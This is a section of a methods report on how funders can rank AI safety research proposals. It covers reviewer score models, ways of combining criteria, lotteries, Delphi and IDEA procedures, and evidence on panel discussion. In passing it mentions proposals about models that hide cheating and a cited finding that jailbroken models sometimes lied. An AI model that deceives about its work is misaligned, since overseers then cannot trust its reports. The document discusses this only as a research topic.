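Reviewers' lists of favourites often conflicted with their own scores. One reviewer's list contradicted their scores on 22 pairs of proposals, and the most consistent list did so on two. The model treats these conflicts as random error, but reviewers may have learned something in the discussion or felt freer to disagree in private.

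Like the Bradley–Terry model, the Mallows–Binomial model assumes that all reviewers judge by the same criteria. Pearce and Erosheva suggest extending it to look for groups of reviewers with different preferences.

The model also assumes that a proposal's quality determines how widely its scores vary. For the proposal in 13th place, the model implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, but its actual scores ran from 2.5 to 4.5. Pearce and Erosheva found the binomial assumption reasonable for the panel as a whole, and they name alternatives for panels where it isn't.

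An invented example from Gallo and colleagues shows how much the choice of model can matter. Sixteen reviewers score two leading proposals from 0 (best) to 4 and also rank them:

| Reviewers | Score for proposal 1 | Score for proposal 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 | Proposal 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | Proposal 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | Proposal 2 |

The bootstrap on scores alone gives proposal 2 a 90% chance of belonging in first place, while the Mallows–Binomial model puts proposal 1 first with almost complete certainty. Gallo and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because two unusual reviewers no longer decide the result. But if those two had found a fatal flaw in proposal 1, the model would still rank it first with almost complete certainty. The model's probabilities reflect how much the result would vary with another set of similar reviewers, but not the chance that most of the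 reviewers have missed something.

### Combining criteria

Reviewers often rate each proposal on several criteria, and the organiser then has to combine the ratings. Suppose one proposal gets 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another gets 2 and 3. The first ranks higher if the organiser adds the ratings (6 to 5), but the second ranks higher if the organiser multiplies them (6 to 5).

Adding a proposal's scores lets a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another. Multiplying makes more sense when one criterion is the value of success and the other is its probability. For example, a project worth 100 if it succeeds, with a 10% chance of success, is worth 10 on average.

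Multiplying a proposal's ratings on two criteria can produce a different ranking depending on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 5, a proposal rated 5 and 1 has a product of 5, which beats the product of 4 for a proposal rated 2 and 2. If the form had numbered the same five boxes from 0 to 4, the ratings would have been 4 and 0 against 1 and 1, and the first proposal would have lost by 0 to 1. Changing the starting number never changes which proposal has the larger sum. A tractability rating of 1 out of 5 is also not a probability, so an organiser who wants to multiply should ask reviewers directly for a probability of success and a value.

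The result can also depend on whether the organiser multiplies each reviewer's ratings before averaging across reviewers, or averages first. Suppose one reviewer rates a proposal 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another rates it 1 and 5. Each reviewer's product is 5, so the average product is also 5. If the organiser averages the ratings first, the proposal gets 3 on both criteria and a product of 9, even though one reviewer thinks it is intractable and the other thinks it is unimportant. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied averages in their survey, so this kind of disagreement could have raised an area's rank.

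Many organisers let each reviewer decide how much each criterion counts. In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues asked reviewers to score a proposal's high-level idea, its approach and its overall quality separately, and used only the overall scores to decide which proposal a reviewer preferred. But reviewers can agree on every criterion and still disagree overall. Suppose everyone gives the monitor proposal 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, and the confession proposal 3 and 5. A reviewer who counts importance double prefers the monitor proposal by 12 to 11, while one who counts tractability double prefers the confession proposal by 13 to 9.

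Organisers have tried to prevent this by giving reviewers a rule. At the 2013 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the chairs wanted exciting but imperfect papers to beat safe, solid ones. They asked reviewers to score each paper from 1 to 6 on eight criteria, and to strongly accept any paper with at least one 5 or 6 and no 1s. Many reviewers ignored the rule, and Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) point out in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* that a boring paper whose only strength was clear writing could qualify.

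Noothigattu and colleagues propose learning the weights from the reviews. Their method considers functions that turn criteria scores into an overall score, where better criteria scores never lower the result. It chooses the function whose results are closest to the overall scores reviewers gave and applies it to every review, so reviews with the same criteria scores get the same overall score. In their experiments, a paper's final score was the median of its new overall scores.

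"Closest" can be defined in many ways. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, within a large family of measures, only the sum of absolute differences meets three requirements. When reviewers all agree, the result must match their judgement, a paper with better scores must not rank below one with worse scores, and reviewers must not be able to gain by misreporting their overall scores.

Some measures that look sensible can rank papers wrongly. One of them plots each reviewer's scores for two papers as a point, then takes the combined scores from the position with the smallest total distance to all the points. Suppose three reviewers give one paper scores of 2, 0 and 0 and another paper 0, 1 and 0. The first paper has the better set of scores, but it gets a lower combined score, 0.25 compared with 0.30.

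Noothigattu and colleagues applied their method to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference. It selected 79.2% of the 649 papers that the conference had accepted and would have replaced the other 135 or so. A new committee might have changed more, since a second committee at NeurIPS would have rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Noothigattu and colleagues believe that their selection is better because it reflects the whole community's opinion, but they had no independent measure of quality to test this. A community can also weigh criteria badly, and if most safety researchers overvalue quick experiments, the method will impose that preference on the rest.

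The proofs also assume that all reviewers give a paper the same score on each criterion. Barceló and colleagues show that the guarantees can fail when these scores differ, and that a reviewer may then change the result greatly by slightly misreporting an opinion. The organisers of AAAI 2022 used the method more cautiously, to find reviews whose overall score seemed to reflect an unusual weighting of the criteria. A panel with a few dozen proposals could do the same by eye.

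### When pooling helps

Pooling judgements improves accuracy when reviewers make different mistakes. Condorcet's jury theorem describes the simplest case, in which each reviewer independently picks the better of two proposals with the same probability, above 50%. A majority is then right more often than a single reviewer, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

Suppose each reviewer is right 62% of the time, which is the accuracy that the agreement rate in *TASTE* implies if errors are independent. The chance that at least three out of five are right is

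10 × 0.62³ × 0.38² + 5 × 0.62⁴ × 0.38 + 0.62⁵ ≈ 0.72

A majority of fifteen reviewers would be right about 83% of the time. But pooling lowers accuracy when reviewers are right less than half the time, as they might be on pairs where the better proposal looks odd. If each reviewer is right 45% of the time, a majority of five is right 41% of the time.

Shared errors can remove the whole gain from combining judgements, even when each reviewer is right more often than not. Suppose that on 60% of pairs the better proposal also looks better, and each reviewer picks it 90% of the time. On the other 40%, an assumption that all the reviewers share makes the worse proposal look better, and each reviewer picks the better one only 20% of the time. A single reviewer is then right on 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62% of pairs. A majority of five is right on 99% of the straightforward pairs and 6% of the misleading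 ones, which also comes to 62%. A very large panel would be right on 60%, because it would get every misleading pair wrong.

These reviewers would agree with one another on about 76% of pairs, while independent reviewers with the same accuracy would agree on 53%. An organiser who picks reviewers because they agree may therefore gain little from pooling their judgements. A reviewer from another research tradition can be more useful than a slightly more accurate one from the same tradition, if the two traditions make different assumptions.

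Low agreement among reviewers doesn't guarantee that combining their judgements will help, either. Reviewers who share a mild preference for fashionable methods will often disagree, but their majority vote will favour those methods more consistently than a single reviewer would.

### Pooled rankings and consensus

An organiser calculates a pooled ranking from the reviewers' separate judgements, and nobody on the panel has to endorse the result. To reach a consensus, the members must accept one ranking as the panel's own, even if some privately prefer another.

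A pooled ranking can hide disagreement among reviewers. Scores of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as scores of 1, 3 and 5, although in the first case everyone finds the proposal acceptable and in the second one reviewer loves it and another thinks it worthless. The pooled ranking may also differ from every reviewer's own ranking. When five reviewers each submitted either A, B, C or B, C, A, the Borda count gave B, A, C.

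A consensus ranking doesn't show who gave way or why. Suppose the same five reviewers meet and agree to put A first. The two who preferred B may have changed their minds, run out of time, deferred to a senior colleague or traded their support for help with another proposal. A funder who reads only "the panel recommends A" can't tell a 5–0 result from a 3–2 result. The funder may also take five signatures for five independent opinions, even if four members followed the fifth.

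Consensus also has advantages. Members can notice when two proposals conflict, and those who have accepted a result may be more willing to defend it to rejected applicants.

An organiser can keep much of the information that either method hides by recording each reviewer's private ranking and publishing the vote count for each pair of proposals. A funder can then see, for example, that B beat C by 5 to 0 but A beat B by only 3 to 2. The S-Process keeps such differences by letting each recommender direct money separately.

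### Proposals too close to separate

A list numbered from 1 to 74 seems to separate every proposal from its neighbours, but reviewers' judgements rarely justify that. Intervals on ranks help, and a funder can also ask how likely each proposal is to belong among the funded ones. In the panel of 28 proposals, Gallo and colleagues calculated these chances for different numbers of grants:

| Proposal | One grant | Two grants | Three grants |
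|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 58% | 83% | 100% |
| 19 | 33% | 59% | 100% |
| 25 | 10% | 58% | 100% |

If the panel has two grants to award, proposal 17 is a fairly safe choice. The panel has almost no basis for choosing between the other two, because their average scores were identical and the reviewers split evenly over which was better.

A funder can choose between proposals of similar quality by lot. The Swiss National Science Foundation, Switzerland's main public research funder, has allowed this since 2021 for applications near the funding line. For their panel of 18 proposals, Pearce and Erosheva suggest that a funder with money for six could fund the top four and choose the other two from three close contenders, perhaps by lottery.

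A partial lottery like this still uses the reviewers' judgement to fund the best proposals and reject the worst. It also prevents prestige or friendship from deciding close cases, and it spares the panel a long argument over differences it can't detect. Adding reviewers would often be a poor alternative, because if each had only a 55% chance of picking the better of two proposals, it would take about 27 independent reviewers for a majority to be right 70% of the time.

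Gallo and colleagues would rather reduce the noise by asking reviewers for more information, such as lists of favourites. They think their probabilities would also be useful to funders who hold lotteries. A lottery also discards any weak information the panel has. If the panel's slight favourite is the better proposal 55% of the time, the funder does better by following the panel than by tossing a coin, as long as the panel's preference isn't just a bias.

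Less reliable panels also leave more to chance, because vague criteria and hurried reading widen the intervals. If every proposal whose interval crosses the funding line enters the draw, wider intervals make the draw larger. The proposal whose interval ran from 7th to 17th place would have entered a draw for the last of ten grants, although its estimated place was 13th. With agreement as low as in *TASTE*, most of the list might qualify for the draw, and the funder would be paying reviewers to do little more than remove a few weak proposals.

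How much a funder can lose by using a lottery also depends on why the proposals seem tied. If they are almost equally valuable, the funder loses little whichever one wins. But two proposals can have the same score because reviewers understand neither, and one may be worth ten times as much as the other. A lottery is then no worse than the panel's guess, but the funder would gain far more by finding a reviewer who can tell them apart.

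## Does discussion improve a ranking, and how should it be run?

Discussion makes people more accurate on questions of fact, especially when several small groups talk separately and someone averages their answers. The evidence that it improves judgments of research proposals is much weaker. In experiments with grant panels, discussion increased agreement among reviewers on the same panel, but it did not increase their agreement with a second panel that judged the same applications.

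### Three procedures

Discussion lets people share information but also pressures them to conform. Three well-known procedures are meant to reduce that pressure while still letting people share information.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. The experts never meet.

1. Each expert privately answers a questionnaire and gives reasons.
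2. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
3. Each expert privately answers again. Those whose answers are far from the middle explain why.
4. The organiser repeats the last two steps until the answers stop changing much, then combines them, often by taking the median.

Anonymity is meant to stop reviewers from deferring to a famous colleague, and it lets them change their minds without embarrassment. The repeated rounds give a reviewer with unusual information a chance to persuade the rest. But reviewers can't question one another directly, so two who understand the word "monitor" differently could exchange comments for several rounds without noticing the difference. A reviewer may also move towards the middle answer just because it is in the middle.

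The nominal group technique dates from around 1970. Participants sit in one room but start by working in silence, and at that stage they are a group in name only.

1. Each member silently writes down ideas, such as the strengths and weaknesses of a proposal.
2. The chair goes round the table, takes one idea from each person at a time and lists them all without debate.
3. The group discusses every item on the list in turn.
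4. Each member privately ranks or scores the options, and the chair adds up the results.

Silent writing keeps the group from settling on the first idea it hears, and taking turns keeps talkative members from taking up the whole meeting. Going through the whole list prevents one objection from crowding out the others. The private vote lets a junior member disagree with a senior one. But everyone still knows who suggested each idea, so a senior member's idea may carry extra weight.

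The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer version of Delphi that lets the experts talk to one another between their two private judgements. On numerical questions, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, because thinking about the extremes should reduce overconfidence. The organiser shows everyone's estimates without names before the discussion. During the discussion, the group also checks that everyone has understood the question in the same way. Combining the second estimates arithmetically removes the pressure to reach a consensus.

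Reviewers on ordinary grant panels assess proposals separately, discuss them, and then give final scores. The Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress* compares this sequence to Delphi. But NIH panels lack Delphi's anonymity, because the reviewers assigned to an application announce their scores aloud before and after the discussion.

### Tests on questions with known answers

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested discussion on an audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. Everyone first answered eight questions alone, with 20 seconds for each. One question was the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with a minute for each. Finally, everyone privately answered all eight again.

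The main analysis covers the 280 groups with complete records. One group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five people's first answers. But the average of four groups' answers had about half the error of the average of all 1,400 first answers.

This is possible because averaging removes scattered errors but not shared ones. Suppose people underestimate a tower's height by 40 metres on average, and their answers have a standard deviation of 100 metres. The average of 1,400 answers will still be about 40 metres too low. Now suppose that groups of five underestimate it by only 10 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 60. A single group's typical error is about 61 metres, about the same as the 60 metres for the average of five separate people. Averaging the answers of four groups cuts the typical error to 32 metres, whereas averaging separate people's answers can't bring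 it below 40, however many people there are.

Navajas and colleagues found that the groups' answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first answers. Discussion also reduced the differences between answers within each group but increased the differences between groups. An organiser who runs only one group therefore risks getting a confident answer that is far from the truth.

On the four questions that the groups had not discussed, answering a second time reduced the error of the averaged answers by less than 3%. On the discussed questions, people's private second answers were more accurate overall than the answers their groups had agreed on, though this varied by question. Members of a group tend to share its mistakes, and averaging answers from people in different groups gave 26% less error than averaging the same number of answers from fewer groups.

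In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested IDEA on forecasts. They randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups, which worked remotely. The groups predicted 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef, and the researchers later compared the predictions with what happened. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' predictions, and both improved after discussion. Discussion also revealed that people had understood some questions differently. All eight groups used IDEA, so we can't tell from this test whether a plain Delphi would have done as well.

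The repliCATS project used IDEA to judge published research. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) gave 25 claims from social and behavioural science to five groups of five people. Other researchers had already tried to replicate each claim by repeating the study to see whether the result held up. For each claim, participants spent about 15 minutes reading and estimating the chance of a successful replication, then about 15 minutes discussing it before estimating again.

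Their forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 84% of the claims. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS (Collaborative Assessments for Trustworthy Science) process* reports the same accuracy and a second figure more useful for rankings. Given one claim that replicated and one that did not, the forecasts ranked the one that replicated higher 94% of the time. The agreement rate in *TASTE* implies that single reviewers of safety proposals are right about 62% of the time. This comparison favors repliCATS because it pooled several people's forecasts, but the gap is still large.

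The 84% doesn't show how much the discussion contributed. Wintle and colleagues list earlier projects in which people filled in a survey without discussion. In one, the survey results were correct for 18 of 21 experiments (86%), and in three others they were correct 58%, 61% and 67% of the time. Accuracy evidently depends a lot on which claims the researchers choose. With only 25 claims, the 95% interval around the 84% is also wide, from about 65% to 94%.

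Experts can also make the same mistake on such questions. In a project on cancer biology, 73% of experts' forecasts favoured a successful replication, but none of the five studies replicated. If nearly everyone in a group is too optimistic, there may be nobody to correct them.

### From facts to proposals

A group can estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower well if one member remembers a useful fact or thinks of a good method, and the others recognise that it is right. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to questions where a group can easily judge whether an answer is correct and nobody gains by misleading the others. A funding panel meets neither condition, because reviewers can't easily check a claim that future models will give honest accounts of their work, and some may want their own field to win funding.

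Some disagreements about proposals are factual, and discussion should help with those. In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues traced 26% of the recorded disagreements mainly to misreadings or to earlier work that one reviewer did not know.

Judging a proposal is more like forecasting a replication than like estimating a height, because reviewers and forecasters both have to predict the result of an experiment. But repliCATS participants could see the original study's sample size, statistics and result, while reviewers of the confession proposal would have only a plan. The reviewers would also have to judge how much the result would matter, and no replication study has tested whether people are good at that.

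A funder can ask reviewers to predict whether a project will reach specific milestones and, once the work is done, check which reviewers were right. In the Federation of American Scientists' pilot, 20 experts each reviewed one of five life science proposals. They estimated the chance that the project would reach each of two milestones, and how much reaching them would matter. For the confession proposal, a milestone might be that the trained model admits cheating at least ten percentage points more often than the untrained copy.

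The wording of a milestone matters because authors may be able to meet a vague one without achieving anything useful. Importance is also still a matter of opinion. The pilot's suggested test was to ask a separate panel to rate the finished project years later, so a reviewer would be predicting other people's judgement. The pilot had no discussion or control group, so it can't show whether discussion would improve these forecasts.

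Researchers already use IDEA on questions whose answers can't be checked soon. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants suggested emerging issues, scored them privately and anonymously, discussed them and scored them again. The organisers didn't seek consensus, because they didn't want peer pressure to distort the scores. This shows that IDEA can be used to rank unlike ideas, but not whether the ranking was any good.

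### What happens in grant panels

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, recruited 42 experienced reviewers to judge 25 real applications for cancer research in four panels modelled on the NIH's. In each panel, three assigned reviewers read an application and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then spent about 15 minutes discussing each application in the better half of its list.

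The table shows agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | Assigned reviewers, before | Assigned reviewers, after | Whole panel, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within panels | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

NIH procedure accounts for part of the agreement within panels. The other members of a panel are supposed to score within the range of the assigned reviewers' final scores or announce that they are going outside it. A member who disagrees with the range therefore has to say so in front of the panel, which is harder than scoring inside it.

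The recordings show how quickly scores can change. Two panels discussed an application the researchers call Molloy, and in both, the assigned reviewers' first scores averaged 3. After the discussion in one panel, all three reviewers announced a 4. The chair remarked that 4 was a very good score for an application with such serious problems, and all three changed to a 5. The other panel finished with an average of 3.

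The chair may have been right, but the other panel's chair didn't make the same remark. If a panel adopts a stricter meaning of "4" and applies it to every application, its ranking stays the same and only its scores become hard to compare with another panel's. If the panel applies the stricter meaning to just one application, that application drops in the ranking.

Pier and colleagues conclude that discussion pushed the panels apart, but it is safer to conclude only that it failed to bring them together. For the twelve applications discussed by at least two panels, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points. But each panel discussed only applications that its own reviewers had scored well, which kept the averages close before discussion. That limit no longer applied once discussion began, so the gap could have grown even if discussion had no tendency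 to divide panels.

Other experiments support this more modest conclusion. Pier and colleagues describe a 2012 Finnish study in which Fogelholm and others randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 health research applications. Discussion did not improve reliability. In 2000, Hofer and others found that when pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care, discussion raised agreement within pairs but not between reviewers from different pairs.

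### Why only held-out reviewers can tell

Discussion can increase agreement within a panel in several ways, only some of which improve the panel's judgement. Suppose two panels of three reviewers compare the same pairs of proposals, and each reviewer alone would pick the better proposal 62% of the time, independently of the others. The table shows how often two reviewers would then prefer the same proposal.

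| What happens in each panel | Agreement within the panel | Agreement between members of different panels |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their mind | 53% | 53% |
| Everyone follows one member, chosen at random | 100% | 53% |
| Everyone follows the majority | 100% | 56% |
| Good arguments lead everyone to the better proposal 80% of the time | 100% | 68% |

The last three rows look the same to someone who sees only one panel, because that panel's members agree completely in all three. Agreement with a held-out reviewer from the other panel rises clearly only in the last row, where the discussion helped people find the better proposal. In *TASTE*, agreement with the held-out reviewer did not rise overall.

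Following one member can also waste the other reviewers' work. If single reviewers' scores have a reliability of 0.09, the average of three separate scores should have a reliability of

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

If all three then adopt one person's opinion, their average is no more reliable than that person's score alone, and reliability falls back to 0.09. These figures are very close to the 0.23 and 0.10 that Pier and colleagues found between panels. The match may be luck, because there were so few applications and only the better half were scored again. But an organiser should keep the private first scores, because their average could be more reliable than the result of the meeting.

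Even held-out reviewers can't detect a bias that both panels share, such as a taste for the same fashionable method.

### Who speaks first, and who is senior

Herding means following other people's choices instead of one's own information. If reviewers herd behind the first speaker, a chair could decide a proposal's outcome by choosing who speaks first.

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the order in which reviewers speak affects the outcome. They chose 1,544 papers from the 2020 ICML conference that seemed close to the acceptance line and whose reviewers disagreed. For about half of the papers, chosen at random, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the written discussion and later asked the harshest one to contribute. For the rest, they reversed the order. They asked both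 reviewers in each case to keep the mix of participants similar in the two groups, so that only the order differed.

The conference accepted 21% of the papers whose most favourable reviewer was asked first to open the discussion, and 25% of the others. Herding should have produced the opposite result, but the difference could easily be chance, since its interval runs from 8 points lower to 1 point higher. The test is also weakened because many reviewers ignored the request. The most favourable reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. After a rough correction for this, having the most favourable reviewer open the discussion could still raise a paper's chance of acceptance by about two percentage points, but probably not by much more.

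Reviewers did move towards one another. The spread of scores on each paper shrank by about a fifth, while the average score hardly changed.

Older experiments found that early speakers had more influence. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which the first solution proposed predicted a group's decision better than the members' initial opinions did. But the first speakers in that study had volunteered, and assertive people may both speak first and get their way. A partly randomised study from 1992 found that early speakers did have influence when they stepped in after a general discussion but before anyone else had proposed a decision.

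The ICML reviewers had written their own reviews and could read everyone else's before the discussion began, so they learned little from the opening message. The trial suggests that speaking order matters little once reviewers have exchanged written opinions. Order may still matter in a meeting where people haven't written anything down beforehand.

There is less evidence on the effect of seniority. Stelmakh and colleagues mention a 1991 experiment in which a group's decision depended partly on the status of whoever made the first concrete proposal. In interviews for *Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?*, grant panellists named group dynamics as one influence on the fairness of a review. Wintle and colleagues cite long-term research by Philip Tetlock, who found that forecasters' professional status did not make them more accurate, which weakens the case for deferring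 to senior colleagues. Asking junior reviewers to speak first takes no extra effort, but none of these studies tested whether it improves the ranking of proposals.

Reviewers with a low opinion of a proposal may also speak more. At ICML, a paper's harshest reviewer joined its discussion about 85% of the time, and its most favourable reviewer 79%. This did not lower average scores there, but *A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion in teleconference and face-to-face scientific peer-review panels* found that grant applications often scored worse after discussion than before. An organiser who discusses only some of the proposals should therefore be careful about ranking their post-discussion scores against the scores of proposals that were not discussed.

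### Group size and written discussion

Research cited in *What makes an effective grants peer reviewer?* confirms that larger panels give more reliable results, but not everyone needs to join the same conversation. A 15-minute discussion allows just over a minute per person in a group of twelve and almost four minutes in a group of four.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites research in which small groups found the truth more often than large ones, depending on how strong the members' shared bias was. Its own human judges worked in groups of three or four. A funder with twelve reviewers could divide them into three groups of four and average the private scores they give after discussion. Each group would also supply held-out reviewers for the other two. Navajas and colleagues' results support this arrangement for factual questions, but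 none of these studies compared group sizes on proposals.

*What makes an effective grants peer reviewer?* finds little conclusive evidence that meeting in person is the best way to review grants, although many people regard it as the gold standard. Some studies found slightly more efficient meetings or livelier participation when reviewers met in person. In the retrospective analysis, panels that met by telephone had shorter discussions, but the length of a discussion had little influence on how much the scores changed.

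Reviewers generally like panel discussions. Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020), in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, surveyed them and found favourable opinions of participation and of how well discussion clarified differences. Some complained that the focus was uneven and that colleagues said little about applications they had not been assigned. But reviewers' satisfaction with a meeting doesn't show whether another panel would have reached the same result.

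None of the experiments covered here compared written and spoken discussion of the same proposals. Written discussion leaves a record and lets an organiser hide names, but some people may not take part. At NeurIPS in 2016, reviewers posted a message in the discussion of only 30% of the papers assigned to them. In conversation, people find out sooner that they have read the same sentence differently. An organiser can combine the two by circulating anonymous written reasons first, then holding a short conversation about any points that are still unclear.

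### Which steps have evidence behind them

The strongest evidence favours collecting several private judgements and combining them arithmetically. Tests on factual questions also support splitting people into small groups that discuss separately, and having people judge again privately after discussion instead of forcing a consensus. Evidence from ICML indirectly supports writing reviews before the discussion. Organisers also need private first scores to measure what the discussion changed.

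Much of the rest of the procedure is based on custom. These studies don't show whether anonymous feedback works better than named feedback, whether a third Delphi round is worth the time, or whether a trained facilitator improves the result. The evidence for IDEA as a whole comes mostly from people who helped develop it. Marcoci and colleagues, who recommend it for peer review, belong to the same circle of researchers.

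Discussion also takes a lot of time. At the pace of repliCATS, five people would spend a combined 185 hours discussing 74 proposals. A funder could save time by discussing only the proposals near the cutoff and those on which reviewers disagreed. Dropping the lower half based only on the averages of reviewers' private scores, as the NIH does, is risky when those averages are noisy. The four panels in Pier and colleagues' experiment agreed only slightly more than chance on which applications deserved a discussion (0.20 on the same scale), and one application averaged 3.0 in one panel and 6.3 in another.

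To find out whether the discussions are worth the time, an organiser can have two separate groups rank the same tenth of the proposals, then compare the two groups' rankings before and after they talk. If the rankings are no closer afterwards, averaging the scores reviewers gave privately before the discussion may work just as well and would take much less time.

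## What do arguments reveal that scores do not?

Arguments show why reviewers prefer one proposal to another, and so what might change their minds. Two reviewers could both give the confession proposal a 2, one because she believes somebody has already run the experiment, the other because he doubts that results from small models apply to large ones. A literature search could settle her objection in ten minutes, while his may stay open for years. An organiser who only averages private scores can't tell these two cases apart.

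### Why the reviewers in TASTE disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the paired discussions in *TASTE* and sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, for example about how well a technique will generalise or how future AI systems will behave | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One reviewer misread the proposal | 17% |
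| One reviewer did not know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both reviewers found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how closely a proposal had to answer the prompt | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Anthropic's language model Fable 5 summarised each disagreement from the transcripts, drew up categories from its summaries, and assigned each summary to a category, so a mistake in a summary would carry through to the table. With only 129 cases, the 23% has a margin of error of about seven points, which is too wide to show which of the top three causes is the most common.

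Reviewers can correct a misreading by rereading the text, and can look up earlier work. They can often resolve confusing wording or doubts about the prompt, though they may need to ask the author or the organiser. These four causes account for 37% of the disagreements. Different expectations and weights account for 44%, and in those cases reviewers can usually only identify the difference by arguing. That still helps a funder, who can decide how much novelty should count or pay for a small pilot study to test an expectation.

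One recorded discussion, about proposals on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), contains both kinds of disagreement. The first reviewer ranked proposal A above proposal C with strong confidence. Proposal A would check directly whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, and she defended it as the simplest first step. The second reviewer ranked C above A with weak confidence. He thought A merely did what the prompt asked, and he cited research in which jailbroken models sometimes lied. Such lies might be detectable from the probabilities a model gives to its words.

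Neither reviewer changed the order of the proposals. The first reviewer said she had not seen any relevant papers, so a literature search could have settled part of the dispute, but not how much a simple first step should lose for lacking novelty. She softened her view enough to give both proposals a 3, but still listed A first. Because *TASTE* derives preferences from scores, her preference for A no longer counted.

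Confident reviewers' scores after discussion agreed with held-out reviewers 68% of the time, compared with 57% for plain averages of two partners' original scores. If the comparisons were separate random samples, the true difference could be anywhere from 8 percentage points in favour of averaging to 30 in favour of discussion. Baig and colleagues counted an average only if it separated the two proposals by at least one point, which should have helped averaging by removing many close calls.

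The comparison is some evidence that a confident reviewer needs more than a second score. Baig and colleagues counted an average only if it separated the two proposals by at least a point, which should have removed many close calls, but agreement still did not rise. The comparison can't show that the reasons made the difference, though, because reviewers who talk also learn each other's scores and look at the text again, and either might change a judgement without any argument. To separate these effects, an organiser would need one group that rereads the proposals alone, another that sees only a partner's scores, and a third that hears the partner's reasons.

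### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

If reviewers can't agree on which proposal is better, they may still agree on which arguments about the proposals are good. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, explored this idea with questions that have no known answer and no accepted method for finding one. They collected 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as AI safety, ethics and politics. Each text takes a position, and each critique attacks it. Raters scored every critique from 0 to 1 on several measures, including these:

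- Centrality is how much damage the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true.
- Clarity is how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.

Multiplying a critique's centrality by its strength gives how much it refutes the whole position. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would be enough for Z, so Z has a 75% chance. If X were false, the chance of Z would fall by a third, to 50%, so a critique of X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves the chance of X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. The chance of Z then falls by a sixth, from 75% to 62.5%.

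Scoring arguments can distinguish people who reach a conclusion for good reasons from those who reach it for bad ones. One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Two critiques both conclude that the derivation fails. The first says that the first premise already contains a moral claim, which is wrong because that premise only reports what somebody believes. The second correctly says that the moral claim is in the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true includes calling her moral beliefs true. Three raters gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the correct one 0.95, 1 and 1. A vote on whether the derivation works would have counted the two critics equally.

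Cooper and colleagues claim that on philosophical questions, arguments are easier to rate than conclusions. They point out that philosophers have settled few large debates, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important. For example, people who disagree about utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, can agree that infinite amounts of well-being are a problem for it. They can also agree that this objection is nearly irrelevant if an author has limited the theory to finite cases.

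To test how closely raters agree, four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed the ratings for seven or eight hours over two meetings, with instructions to change a rating only because of the argument itself, not just because others disagreed. Each rater's scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards, where 0 means identical scores. Raters agreed closely on the strength of one critique while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct.

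This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the claim. The test covered only critiques, so there is no matching figure for conclusions. Everyone whose final ratings were averaged had taken part in the discussion. Without separate raters, we can't tell whether the group had moved towards better answers or only towards one another. Only six people rated anything in the dataset, and one of them, Emery Cooper, supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings. The critiques also varied widely in quality, and many were weak ones written by language models. People can agree more easily on a mixture of good and bad arguments than on proposals as similar as those in *TASTE*.

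Much of the improvement may also have come from rechecking the ratings. Cooper rechecked most of hers before the meetings, and this alone brought them closer to the final average, reducing the distance from 0.12 to 0.08. She could consult ratings by language models as she did this, but felt that they added little. An organiser with no time for meetings might therefore get much of the benefit by asking each reviewer to reread the proposals a few days later.

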